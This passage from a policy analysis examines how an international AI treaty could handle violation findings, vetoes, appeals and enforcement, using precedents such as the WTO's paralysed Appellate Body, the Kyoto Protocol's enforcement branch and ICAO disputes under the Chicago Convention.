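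Wasil and colleagues conclude that two-party agreements can avoid gridlock but may collapse when relations worsen. The first point is convincing for routine decisions, because two governments have fewer positions to reconcile than forty. The Krasnoyarsk case suggests that it does not hold for accusations of violations, since a two-party commission can deadlock while the treaty is still working.

Adding members to a council does not prevent deadlock if each member can still block a decision. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct updates to the control lists, and other governments have adopted some controls outside the arrangement. They could not easily expel Russia, because the arrangement has no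 formal expulsion procedure and makes every decision by consensus. An AI agreement that required consensus to update a list of restricted chips would face the same difficulty each time manufacturers released a new generation.

### Complaints that go to the Security Council

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no council of its own. A state that believes another has broken the convention may complain to the UN Security Council, which can start an investigation. A decision on substance needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it by voting against it.

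The Soviet Union held a veto on the UN Security Council while it ran Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. Other governments learned the programme's scale from defectors in 1989 and 1992. They did not know earlier mainly because verification was weak, but the Soviet Union would still have had its veto even if the evidence had been better.

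No state used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal received only two of the nine votes it needed, so the vetoes made no difference. Most governments considered the accusation baseless, so the result may well have been right. But the accuser and the accused both voted, and either could have vetoed an investigation.

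Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. The rule does not apply to Chapter VII, under which the Council can order sanctions or authorise force, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. Members can also avoid the rule by calling a dispute a "situation" or denying that they are parties to it.

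Governments have largely stopped applying the UN Security Council rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting. Lawyers often cite Argentina's abstention in 1960, after Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires, as the last clear example of a party following it. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw. The sponsors had dropped a reference to Chapter VII, so there was an argument that Russia had to abstain. Russia voted against the resolution, and its vote counted as a veto.

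Even when a party to a dispute abstains, the other party's ally may veto the resolution. After mines in the Corfu Channel damaged its ships, Britain took Albania to the Security Council in 1947 and did not vote on its own complaint. The Soviet Union, Albania's ally, vetoed a resolution that would have held Albania responsible. An AI agreement that sent its complaints to the Council would have the same weakness, because the United States and China could each veto resolutions against themselves or their allies.

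### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto argue that great powers will not join an agreement that lets others outvote them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply this argument to AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which describes chips with a built-in processor that would enforce internationally agreed rules. A group of major states, the "approvers", would have to sign each change to the rules. If a large majority could change them instead, other governments might combine against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it uses more than anyone else. They might also force a leading developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably demand enough votes to block changes.

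This is a strong argument for a veto over new rules, but not over findings about a limit that the accused state has already accepted. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It proposes an AI treaty organisation in which governments could veto the basic ethical standards, but it does not extend that veto to disputes.

Early international organisations required unanimity because governments considered imposed decisions a violation of their sovereignty, according to the online survey *lit review of some international organisations*. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries moved towards majority voting, partly because their powers were narrow enough for states to give up their vetoes. This history gives some support for majority voting in a council that decides only whether a training run exceeded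 10²⁴ FLOP, since its task would also be narrow. The comparison is limited, though, because governments would care far more about that decision than they did about postal or telegraph rules.

A state could also abuse a veto over decisions. Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and the chips would lock unless the approvers signed a new set. A state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules while talks continued. But they acknowledge that some people might want each major power to be able to halt AI development, and that a group that could withhold an extension could use that power to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

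Aarne and Petrie point out that governments might accept majority decisions if they were unsure whether they would be in the minority. Governments may also be unsure whether they will be the accuser or the accused. If the United States and China both had vetoes, the United States could block a decision against itself, but China could do the same when the United States accused it. A government that expected to obey the agreement and feared that its rival would cheat should therefore prefer a procedure without vetoes, while one planning to cheat would prefer vetoes. Most governments would probably want freedom of action in either case, so this argument may persuade fewer of them than it should.

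The other main defence of a veto is that it prevents rulings nobody can enforce. A council that declared China in violation and then did nothing might lose authority or push China out of the agreement. The usual reply is that a finding can still guide other governments, as the South China Sea award did. A treaty can also use different voting rules for the finding and the response.

The 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can already find that a state has broken its nuclear inspection agreement, normally by a majority of those voting for or against. Only the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes, can order sanctions. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it.

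Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote. It had prepared the attack long before, but an accused government could reasonably fear that a finding would make force against it easier to justify. That danger would be greater under the MIRI draft, which expressly allows military Protective Actions. The danger is a reason to require strong evidence for a finding and a separate decision before anyone uses force, but it does not justify letting the accused state suppress the finding.

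### Repairing a council of two

Of the possible repairs, existing AI proposals come closest to *adding neutral members*. The elected Council members in the draft agreement on the If Anyone Builds It website could serve as the neutral members. The draft also limits delay. When the Director-General proposes a change to the rules, members have 24 hours to seek consensus, after which a majority of those present and voting decides. The same deadline would suit accusations. Scher and colleagues think powerful states may join their Council, but those states would not necessarily be neutral, and each could still object to a finding.

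A party can block a majority, even a neutral one, by withdrawing its members if the quorum requires their presence. The Jay Treaty of 1794 created a five-member commission to settle British creditors' claims against Americans. Each government named two members, who were to agree on the fifth or draw lots. The fifth member was chosen by lot and was British. In 1799, after repeatedly losing votes, the two American commissioners walked out. The treaty required at least one commissioner from each side to be present, so the work stopped. The governments settled the claims in 1802 for £600,000. An AI council with neutral members would need a quorum that neither the accuser nor the accused could break by leaving.

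*Letting a technical finding stand* would keep the two-member Council but reverse its voting rule. The Technical Body's inspectors would decide whether a violation had occurred, and their conclusion would take effect unless the United States and China both rejected it. No published draft of an AI agreement contains this rule. Aarne and Petrie's majority extension is the nearest equivalent because it also prevents one state from benefiting from deadlock, but it preserves existing rules and does not determine whether a state has committed a violation.

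The evidence for the rule comes from trade. Until 1995, governments adopted GATT panel reports by positive consensus, so the losing side could block them. Panels ruled against European restrictions on banana imports in 1993 and 1994, and the European side blocked both reports. The World Trade Organization then introduced negative consensus. A new panel ruled against Europe's revised banana rules, the appeal judges largely agreed, and members adopted the result automatically in September 1997. The dispute and most of the participants were the same, so the new voting rule is probably why the later ruling was adopted.

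In an AI agreement, the rule would shift political pressure onto the inspectors and whoever appoints them, so it would also need funding that no single government could cut off and an outside authority to appoint the Director-General.

*Referral to an outside tribunal* would remove the decision from the Council, as the adjudication mechanism in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* might do. There is a precedent in the Corfu Channel dispute, where the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council finding against its ally Albania but abstained when the Security Council recommended, by eight votes to none, that Britain and Albania go to the ICJ. The recommendation alone did not settle the court's authority, and the judges relied on a letter in which Albania had agreed to appear.

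An AI treaty should obtain that consent when states join. Referral should not depend on another Council vote, because China could block that vote as easily as the finding itself. If the Council had not decided within, say, ten days of receiving the inspectors' report, the complaining state could take the case to arbitration on its own.

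## Appeals, and how an appeal can stop a ruling

Arbitrators can get the law wrong, and losing states often claim they did. An appeal lets other judges check the ruling. But many treaties suspend a ruling while an appeal is pending, so the losing state may gain more from the delay than from winning the appeal. At the WTO, a government can now delay a ruling indefinitely by appealing, because its appeals body has no judges.

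### What an appeal is for

The main purpose of an appeal is to correct legal errors. In the earlier example, a developer splits a large project into ten training runs, each below the limit. If the treaty requires arbitrators to add related runs together and they overlook that rule, they would clear a project that the treaty forbids. Appeal judges could correct the mistake without another inspection of the data centre.

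Appeals also help keep rulings consistent. One tribunal might count ten training runs where another, a year later, would count one. A developer in Brazil could then do what the treaty forbids in India. A permanent group of appeal judges could settle on one reading of the treaty for both countries.

A losing government may also find a ruling easier to accept after a second group of judges has confirmed it. When governments agreed in 1994 that WTO rulings would take effect almost automatically, they added a right of appeal partly to reassure each other that somebody could correct a bad ruling.

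A treaty can work without appeals. Judgments of the International Court of Justice are final. So was the South China Sea award, because Annex VII of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows an appeal only if both sides agreed to one beforehand. In a dispute over AI, saving a month may matter more than correcting an occasional legal error. Appeals are most justified when a ruling would place a heavy burden on a state and settle the treaty's meaning for all the others.

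### What negotiators would have to settle

The published AI drafts contain almost nothing about appeals, so negotiators would first have to choose which decisions a state may challenge. A finding of violation and the resulting remedy are the obvious candidates. An inspection is a poor candidate, because evidence could disappear while the judges deliberated, and the state can complain about an abusive inspection afterwards. An interim order to stop a training run falls in between. Another judge could review it within a day or two, with the chips kept off in the meantime.

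Who may appeal matters most when a licensing body refuses permission to train a model. If only states can appeal, a hospital group in Brazil must rely on its government, which may not want to use up diplomatic favours on one medical model. If every developer can appeal, large companies might bring more cases than the judges can handle. The law of the sea offers a compromise. The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the deep seabed, and a company sponsored by a state can challenge the refusal of a contract before a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The judges may not replace the Authority's discretion with their own. Appeal judges under an AI agreement could similarly decide whether the licensing body treated two applicants alike, and leave the judgement about safety to the technical staff.

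WTO appeals cover only questions of law, which keeps them short. In an AI case, however, the most serious mistake may be about facts, such as whether a cluster exceeded the training limit. A full rehearing would take too long. The treaty could let appeal judges overturn a factual finding only if no reasonable tribunal could have reached it, or if new evidence appears that the state could not have produced earlier. A government should not be able to hide logs from inspectors and then produce them on appeal.

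The most important choice is whether a ruling applies while an appeal is pending. If the appeal has *suspensive effect*, the ruling has no force until the appeal is over. Ten thousand H100 chips can reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.9 days, so if an appeal suspended an order to stop training, the chips could reach the limit before even a three-day appeal ended. Over the 90 days that the WTO allows its appeal judges, the same chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 31 times the limit.

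Courts often use the opposite rule. A company that challenges a decision of a European Union institution in the EU's courts must normally obey it in the meantime, although the judges can suspend it for good reason. This rule would suit orders to stop a training run, but not orders to delete a model or destroy chips, because a successful appeal could not bring them back. An AI treaty should therefore make the state stop training at once, but let it keep the disputed model under seal until the appeal ends. The sealed copy would be a target for thieves, which is another reason to keep the appeal short.

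The rule also has to cover an accused state that wins. Suppose arbitrators clear China, and the United States appeals. If China could resume the training run immediately, it could finish before the appeal judges met. But if every appeal kept the chips switched off, the United States could extend an unfounded stop simply by appealing. The fairest solution would be to let an appeal judge extend the stop a few days at a time, and only if the accuser can point to a serious error in the ruling.

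### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

A WTO panel's report becomes binding only once the Dispute Settlement Body, which consists of all WTO members, adopts it by negative consensus. Before adoption, a party may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three of its members hear each case, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopts their report by negative consensus too.

WTO appeal judges serve up to two four-year terms. The WTO's members appoint them by positive consensus, so one government can block an appointment. The Dispute Settlement Body may not adopt a panel report until any appeal against it is complete. Although no government can veto a ruling directly, if one government blocks enough appointments, any losing government can stop a ruling by filing an appeal that there are too few judges to hear.

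In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, because it disagreed with rulings he had helped write. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. Four members remained at the end of that year and three by October 2018. On 10 December 2019 two more members' terms expired, leaving one, as *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear New Appeals* (2020) recounts. The Appellate Body could no longer take new cases, and the last member left in November 2020.

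The Biden and second Trump administrations have both continued the block. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, that governments start choosing new judges. The United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

### Appeals into the void

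A government that loses before a WTO panel can now *appeal into the void*, that is, to an appeals body that cannot sit, which leaves the panel's ruling without legal effect. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that in January 2026, in a case brought by China, a panel found that tax credits under the American Inflation Reduction Act broke three WTO agreements because they rewarded the use of domestic content. The United States appealed the following month. At a meeting on 24 February, it also blocked the appointment of new judges to the appeals body for the 95th time, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

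Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, examined the 25 panel reports issued from 2020 to 2022. In three cases, both sides had already committed to a substitute appeal procedure. Governments appealed 18 of the other 22 reports (82 per cent) into the void.

The accused government filed 17 of the 18 appeals, because an appeal that nobody will hear cancels a ruling against it but does nothing for a complainant whose claim the panel has rejected. A complainant that persuades the panel therefore still has to hope that the accused government accepts the ruling.

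The United States filed eight of the appeals, India three, and the European Union, China, South Korea and Indonesia one each. Even governments that opposed the American blockade were willing to benefit from it. In an AI agreement, one great power could leave the appeals court without judges, and any other party accused of a forbidden training run could then escape a ruling by appealing.

Between 25 and a little over 30 such appeals are probably still blocked, depending on what one counts. Jorge Castro, who directs the WTO's legal affairs division, put the total at 25 in September 2026, including four in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). But the WTO's annual report had already counted pending appeals in 25 disputes at the end of 2022. That figure probably includes appeals that were waiting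 when the Appellate Body stopped work, and governments have settled some disputes since.

The void also seems to deter complaints. Pahis found that members started about seven disputes a year from 2020 to 2022, compared with an average of 24 a year over the previous quarter-century. Bown and Mavroidis (*Things Have Changed*, 2024) note that governments filed fewer disputes in 2022 than in any other year, and think that the prospect of an appeal into the void must have contributed. The pandemic and the growing use of tariffs outside WTO rules may also have contributed, so the size of the void's effect is uncertain.

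Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a "myth" that the system no longer works. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have brought 55 cases since the paralysis began. A panel ruling can still help two governments reach a settlement, and some losing governments comply. That is of some use in trade disputes, where the parties can bargain over money for years, but a ruling that only improved a state's bargaining position would do little for it if it wanted to stop a rival's training run.

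### The American complaints and the replies

The United States says it blocked the judges because they had exceeded their authority. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five of its complaints:

- The judges disregarded the 90-day limit for deciding appeals.
- Judges whose terms had ended went on working on cases.
- The judges gave opinions on questions that they did not need to answer.
- They reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws, which the United States regards as a question of fact for the panel.
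- They claimed that later panels should treat their rulings as precedents.

The broader complaint behind these is that the judges created obligations governments had never agreed to. At the October 2026 meeting the United States said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The best-known concerns "zeroing", an American method of calculating whether foreign firms sell goods in the United States at unfairly low prices. The method ignores sales at higher prices, which makes the average price look lower and raises the duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, relying on the text's requirement that prices be compared fairly. The United States replied that nothing in the text prohibited the method.

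Some of the complaints are justified. The judges often missed the deadline, although longer cases and, later, empty seats made that hard to avoid. They had also adopted, without the members' approval, the rule that let departing judges finish their cases. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that addressed most of the complaints. It would have restated the 90-day limit, kept the judges away from questions of fact and confirmed that their rulings did not bind later panels. The United States rejected it, arguing that new wording was useless unless members understood why the judges had ignored the old wording.

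Other members argue that the United States cannot suspend its obligations while it waits for reforms. The WTO's rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, as Colombia repeated in November. The United States has offered few specific demands. A paper it circulated in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to the Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which also reports no movement on dispute settlement reform since December 2024.

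*Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) distinguishes three explanations scholars have offered for the crisis: judges who went too far, poor governance within the WTO, and the collapse of the political bargain behind free trade. If the third is right, better appointment rules would have kept the judges in office but might not have made the United States obey them. The United States had the most at stake. Of the 327 disputes brought against the European Union, the United States, China or Russia between 1995 and September 2025, 165 were against the United States. It was also the most frequent complainant, with 124 cases, so by disabling the judges it lost a useful way to pursue its own complaints.

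An AI agreement can easily prevent the complaints about deadlines and departing judges by including clear rules. The complaint about overreach is harder to prevent, because a judge who interprets an unclear rule always adds something to it. It might help to let governments change an interpretation they dislike for future cases. WTO members can already adopt a binding interpretation of their agreements by a three-quarters majority, but they have never done so. An AI agreement could set a lower threshold, perhaps two-thirds. The losing state would still have to obey the ruling against it, but would have less reason to attack the judges.

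### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020 nineteen WTO members, counting the European Union as one, announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the Appellate Body. It relies on a WTO rule that lets two governments submit a dispute to arbitration if both agree. Participants promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals in their disputes with each other, and not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear appeals. WTO members do not have to adopt an award for it to take effect, so a government cannot stop it by blocking adoption.

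The participants choose three arbitrators at random from a standing pool of ten to hear each appeal. The arbitrators have 90 days, may consider only questions of law, and may decide only what is necessary to resolve the dispute. Several of the rules respond to American complaints.

Membership of the WTO arbitration scheme has grown steadily. Cambodia's accession brought it to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Members include China, Japan, Brazil, Britain and the European Union, but the United States, India and Indonesia have not joined.

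The first award concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia appealed on 6 October 2022, and the arbitrators sent their award to the parties 74 days later, on 19 December. The second came in July 2025, in a case about Chinese court orders that stopped owners of telecommunications patents from suing abroad. The panel had largely sided with China, but the arbitrators reversed it on important points, again within 90 days. Turkey, which does not participate, also agreed to a one-off appeal arbitration with the European Union over medicines, and those arbitrators took 90 days.

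The patent case is encouraging for AI agreements because China, a great power, had promised in advance to accept an appeal, took part in it, and lost on a matter of industrial policy. But China could comply without giving up anything vital, and two awards are too few to show how participants would behave after a more damaging defeat.

The arrangement does not bind governments that stay outside it, such as the United States and India, which filed 11 of the 18 appeals that Pahis studied. Participants can also appeal into the void against an outsider. The European Union did so in a recent dispute with Indonesia over steel duties, and Indonesia cross-appealed. In the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), the EU complained that Indonesia had declined repeated invitations to join the arrangement or to accept a similar one for their disputes alone.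 Indonesia had earlier appealed into the void itself in a case about raw materials.

The arrangement is also vulnerable because its participants choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, so any one of them could in principle block the pool's renewal. They agreed on an updated pool in June 2025, perhaps because governments that join voluntarily want the arrangement to work. An AI agreement would include governments that joined under pressure, and it should not depend on their goodwill.

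In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) hope that the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member. They also studied whether ideas from the WTO's reform talks could improve it, and concluded that many would weaken the review of panel rulings. Van den Bossche sat on the Appellate Body until 2017, so he has a personal stake in its reputation, but the warning is reasonable. Judges who can only decide a narrow question within a short deadline will provoke less opposition, but they will also correct fewer mistakes.

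### Agreeing not to appeal

Two governments can more simply keep an appeal from blocking a panel's ruling by promising in advance to accept the ruling. Indonesia and Vietnam did this in March 2019, when they agreed not to appeal the next ruling in a steel dispute if the Appellate Body had fewer than three members available. WTO members are now considering the idea more widely, and in October 2026 they held an information session that covered ways to make panel reports final.

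Governments need to make the promise before a dispute, because a government that has already lost knows what it would gain by appealing. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* points out that members could have limited the damage after 2019 by letting panel reports stand, but the losing members generally appealed instead.

Governments do sometimes agree later, if each gets something. Indonesia won a case about European restrictions on palm oil and asked for permission to retaliate. In June 2026 the two sides agreed to put that request on hold and first settle whether the European Union had complied, with an appeal to arbitrators if necessary. Indonesia kept its right to retaliate later, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). An AI agreement could not count on such bargains, because the accused state would finish its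 model during the negotiations.

Some evidence also suggests that losing governments will accept a first ruling when an appeal cannot block it. Pahis found that the accused governments appealed in two of five disputes where the parties had agreed to appeal only through arbitration. Five cases are too few to prove much, but the contrast with 82 per cent suggests that many of the appeals into the void were attempts to escape the ruling rather than to correct it.

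### Appointing judges without unanimity

The WTO could quickly end its crisis over appeals if a majority of members could appoint the judges. Its founding agreement allows votes when consensus fails, but the rules on dispute settlement require the Dispute Settlement Body to decide by consensus. Some lawyers argue members could avoid this requirement by voting in the WTO's General Council instead. Governments have never tried this, partly because they fear the United States would leave and partly because most want to keep consensus for other matters, where it protects them too.

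UNCITRAL, a United Nations commission, is drafting a statute that would avoid this problem for another kind of dispute, claims by foreign investors against governments. Its *Draft statute of a standing mechanism for the resolution of international investment disputes* (2025) would create a permanent tribunal and an appeals tribunal. A conference of all the parties would elect the members of both and adopt the budget. It would try to reach consensus, and if that failed, four-fifths of those present and voting could decide. The draft includes a question for negotiators about whether elections should need an attempt at consensus at all. Separate articles cover a committee to screen candidates and the replacement of members who resign or whom the conference removes.

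A four-fifths threshold is hard to meet. If all 166 WTO members voted, filling a seat on the Appellate Body would take 133 votes, and Colombia's proposal has 132 sponsors. The proposal would fail by one vote if every other government opposed it, though in practice a few would probably abstain. A simple majority or a two-thirds threshold would be safer for electing judges, as long as no single bloc could choose all of them.

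The draft statute is better protected against boycotts than the book draft, which has no rule to overcome a boycott of its Council. Under the statute, a vote normally requires a majority of the parties to be present. If fewer attend, the chair can put the same question to the next meeting, where four-fifths of those who attend can decide it. A boycott could therefore delay an election by one meeting but not prevent it.

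The ICJ has the most thorough protection against deadlock. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect its judges separately. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both, and no state has a veto. In 2017 Britain withdrew its candidate after most of the General Assembly had backed an Indian judge, and the court had no British member for the first time. If repeated rounds leave a seat empty, a joint committee of the two bodies can propose a candidate, and if that also fails, the sitting judges fill the seat. Judges stay in office until their successors arrive.

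### Kyoto: the decision stands unless three-quarters reject it

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. An enforcement branch of ten people, who did not represent their governments, decided whether a country had broken its limit. The country then had 45 days to appeal to the meeting of all the parties.

The decision stood while the appeal was pending. The parties could set it aside only by a three-quarters majority of those voting. If they did, they had to send the case back to the enforcement branch instead of replacing the decision with their own. If the country did not appeal in time, the decision became final.

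These rules reversed the incentives that have damaged the WTO. Under Kyoto, a country could not benefit from a meeting that reached no result, because the decision against it remained in force. If 192 parties voted, the country would have needed 144 votes to overturn the decision.

The rule could work even in the MIRI draft's two-member Executive Council. Three-quarters of two members means both, so if inspectors found that China had exceeded the training limit, China could not overturn the finding on appeal without American support. Disqualifying China would not change that. But if the inspectors had cleared China and the United States appealed, disqualifying China would let the United States overturn the decision alone.

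Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country could appeal only against a decision about its emissions limit, and only on the ground that it had been denied a fair procedure. An appeal could not correct a legal mistake if the enforcement branch had followed a fair procedure. Governments with interests of their own would decide any appeal, and they normally met once a year.

Only one country ever appealed. In November 2009 the enforcement branch found that Croatia had calculated its permitted emissions incorrectly, and suspended it from trading emissions with other countries. Croatia appealed in January 2010. The parties discussed the appeal without reaching a decision, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. The suspension stayed in force throughout. The rule therefore stopped an appeal from blocking a decision, at least against a small country with little at stake. But if Croatia had been right, it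 would have wrongly lost more than a year and a half of trading.

### Chicago: a council decides and a court hears the appeal

Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, any party may take an aviation dispute to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) if negotiation fails. A Council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. The losing side has 60 days to appeal, either to arbitrators both sides accept or to the ICJ. If a dispute has to go to arbitration and one side will not name its arbitrator, Article 85 lets the President of the Council appoint one.

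This design handles the voting problem better than the MIRI draft does, and appeals go to judges whose election no ICAO member can block. But a serious flaw is that, under Article 86, an appeal suspends every decision except one about whether an airline is obeying the convention, which normally remains in force.

Qatar's dispute with its neighbours shows the harm this can do. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the Council that October. The four governments argued that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, and that an aviation body had no authority to judge it. In June 2018 the Council rejected their objection to the main complaint by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had seats on the Council but could not vote.

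The four governments appealed within a week. Two years later, in July 2020, the ICJ unanimously dismissed the appeals, holding that the Council could decide an aviation dispute even if it was part of a larger quarrel. The Council never considered whether the closures were legal, because the governments settled in January 2021. By then the airspace had been closed for three and a half years, and the appeals, which concerned only jurisdiction, had taken up more than half of that time.

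An AI agreement should not allow a separate appeal about jurisdiction. The first tribunal could decide the whole case, and the losing state could then raise its objection to jurisdiction along with any others. A state that was right about jurisdiction would have to defend itself in a case that should never have started, but that would do much less harm than a two-year pause at the outset.

The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in May 2025, when it found that Russia had violated the convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The case concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands, which had lost many citizens, brought the case against Russia in March 2022. The Council rejected Russia's objections to its jurisdiction in 2023, and Russia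 withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024.

Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025, and the case appears to be still pending. Under Article 86, the Council's ruling has no force until the court decides. If this appeal takes as long as Qatar's did, the judgment would come in late 2027, more than thirteen years after the attack. Russia could suspend the ruling by appealing even though it had stayed away from the last year of the Council's proceedings. A treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that boycotts the first stage to obey the ruling while it appeals.

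The appeal in the MH17 case is at least before a working court. The International Court of Justice has fifteen judges, and Russia cannot stop the UN from electing new ones. The weakness of the Chicago Convention's system is delay. An AI agreement could remove most of that delay by combining the Convention's rule on who hears an appeal with the Kyoto Protocol's rule that a decision stands during the appeal.

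### Combining the safeguards

Suppose that arbitrators find that China trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the data centre in western China. The interim order has already shut off the chips, and the ruling keeps them off. China has five days to appeal. An outside official draws three appeal judges by lot from a reserve list, leaving out citizens of the two sides, and the judges have 30 days to decide. If they do not, the arbitrators' ruling becomes final, so China would want the judges to meet.

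The deadline could instead tempt the United States, after winning the first ruling, to delay the appeal until the 30 days ran out. The reserve list makes this harder, since the United States could not win by persuading one judge to resign. The treaty could also pause the deadline for a few days whenever a judge had to be replaced.

The state would suffer most of the harm from a mistaken order to stop. A common fund could repay the $16.8 million that ten thousand idle chips would cost over the 35 days of the appeal, but it could not restore a lead over a competitor that had kept training, or help patients who had needed a medical model a month sooner. The state could also lose a military advantage. These losses are a reason to let the appeal judges lift the stop early if the first ruling looks weak, or let the run continue under inspection if its purpose is plainly harmless. They do not justify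 suspending every order to stop during an appeal, because a completed model may also be impossible to undo.

The table applies each safeguard to the WTO's collapse and gives its main cost.

| Safeguard | What it would have changed at the WTO | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Automatic appointment:* an outside official fills a seat that stays empty past a deadline | The United States could have delayed appointments but not prevented them | Governments lose control over who judges them, and the official becomes a target for pressure and accusations of bias |
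| *Judges stay until replaced* | Six of the seven judges could have remained after December 2019, because only one had resigned | A government that likes the current judges can keep them by blocking successors; tired or outdated judges may stay for years |
| *A reserve list* of judges whom the parties approve when they join | Substitutes could have heard appeals when fewer than three judges remained | The fund must pay people who may rarely sit, and their technical knowledge will date quickly |
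| *A deadline* after which the first ruling becomes final | An appeal to the empty Appellate Body would have left the panel's ruling binding | A legal error can become permanent, and the winner gains from delay |
| *No suspensive effect* | Losing governments would have had to comply while they waited | A state may lose time, money or a strategic lead to a wrongful stop, and compensation can restore only the money |

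## Enforcing a decision, and what happens when none is reached

Somebody still has to carry out a ruling that survives an appeal. No international force could switch off a data centre in western China, so China would have to comply or other governments would have to pressure it. If the agreement's institutions never reach a ruling, those governments must decide whether to act without one.

### Remedies in the drafts

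The table shows how the remedies for a violation would work under the MIRI draft, where the Council needs consensus.

| Remedy | Who must agree | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring, or restrictions on AI activities | United States and China | The Technical Body, if the accused state admits its staff |
| Surrender of AI hardware | United States and China | The accused state |
| Sanctions | United States and China, to call for them | Each government that chooses to impose them |
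| Protective Actions | United States and China, to recommend them; nobody else, if one party acts alone | Any party |

More monitoring would be easiest at a declared data centre, where inspectors already work. The American inspector could also restrict China's research without the Council by refusing to approve any Chinese training run above 10²² FLOP, and China could do the same to American runs. If both did so, permitted research would stop in both countries while the suspected run continued elsewhere.

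A state will surrender hardware only by choice or under threat. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so ten thousand would be worth about $310 million. In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after the United States threatened air strikes, but it hid part of its programme for more than a decade. An order to surrender chips would therefore be of limited use without a reliable inventory of the state's chips.

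The Council can call for sanctions but cannot impose them. Wasil and colleagues explain that even when the UN Security Council orders sanctions, each member state has to put them into effect at home and report back. Scher and colleagues suggest that their Council could also take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. But *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

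Under the treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose, an AI safety institute could stop a company only if the institute's own government backed the order. A pause would therefore be hardest to enforce when that government was running the project.

The MIRI draft gives only a rough order for escalation, with Protective Actions as the last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how governments should respond to violations as an open research question, and suggests the US government is best placed to answer it because it has most of the relevant expertise. Other governments would probably want a say.

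### Protective Actions without a ruling

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any party take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The target need not have joined the agreement. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and can include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips, and military strikes on hardware.

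Under the article, a state can act without a ruling, an inspection or even a complaint. Suppose the United States accuses China of the run in western China and China blocks a finding. The United States can then judge its own evidence and proceed alone. Lawyers call this *self-help*, because the state that claims an injury also enforces the claim. Blocking a finding would therefore not protect China from punishment, because the decision would pass to its accuser.

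Article XII contains several limits on self-help:

- Protective Actions are a last resort. A state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies or when time is short.
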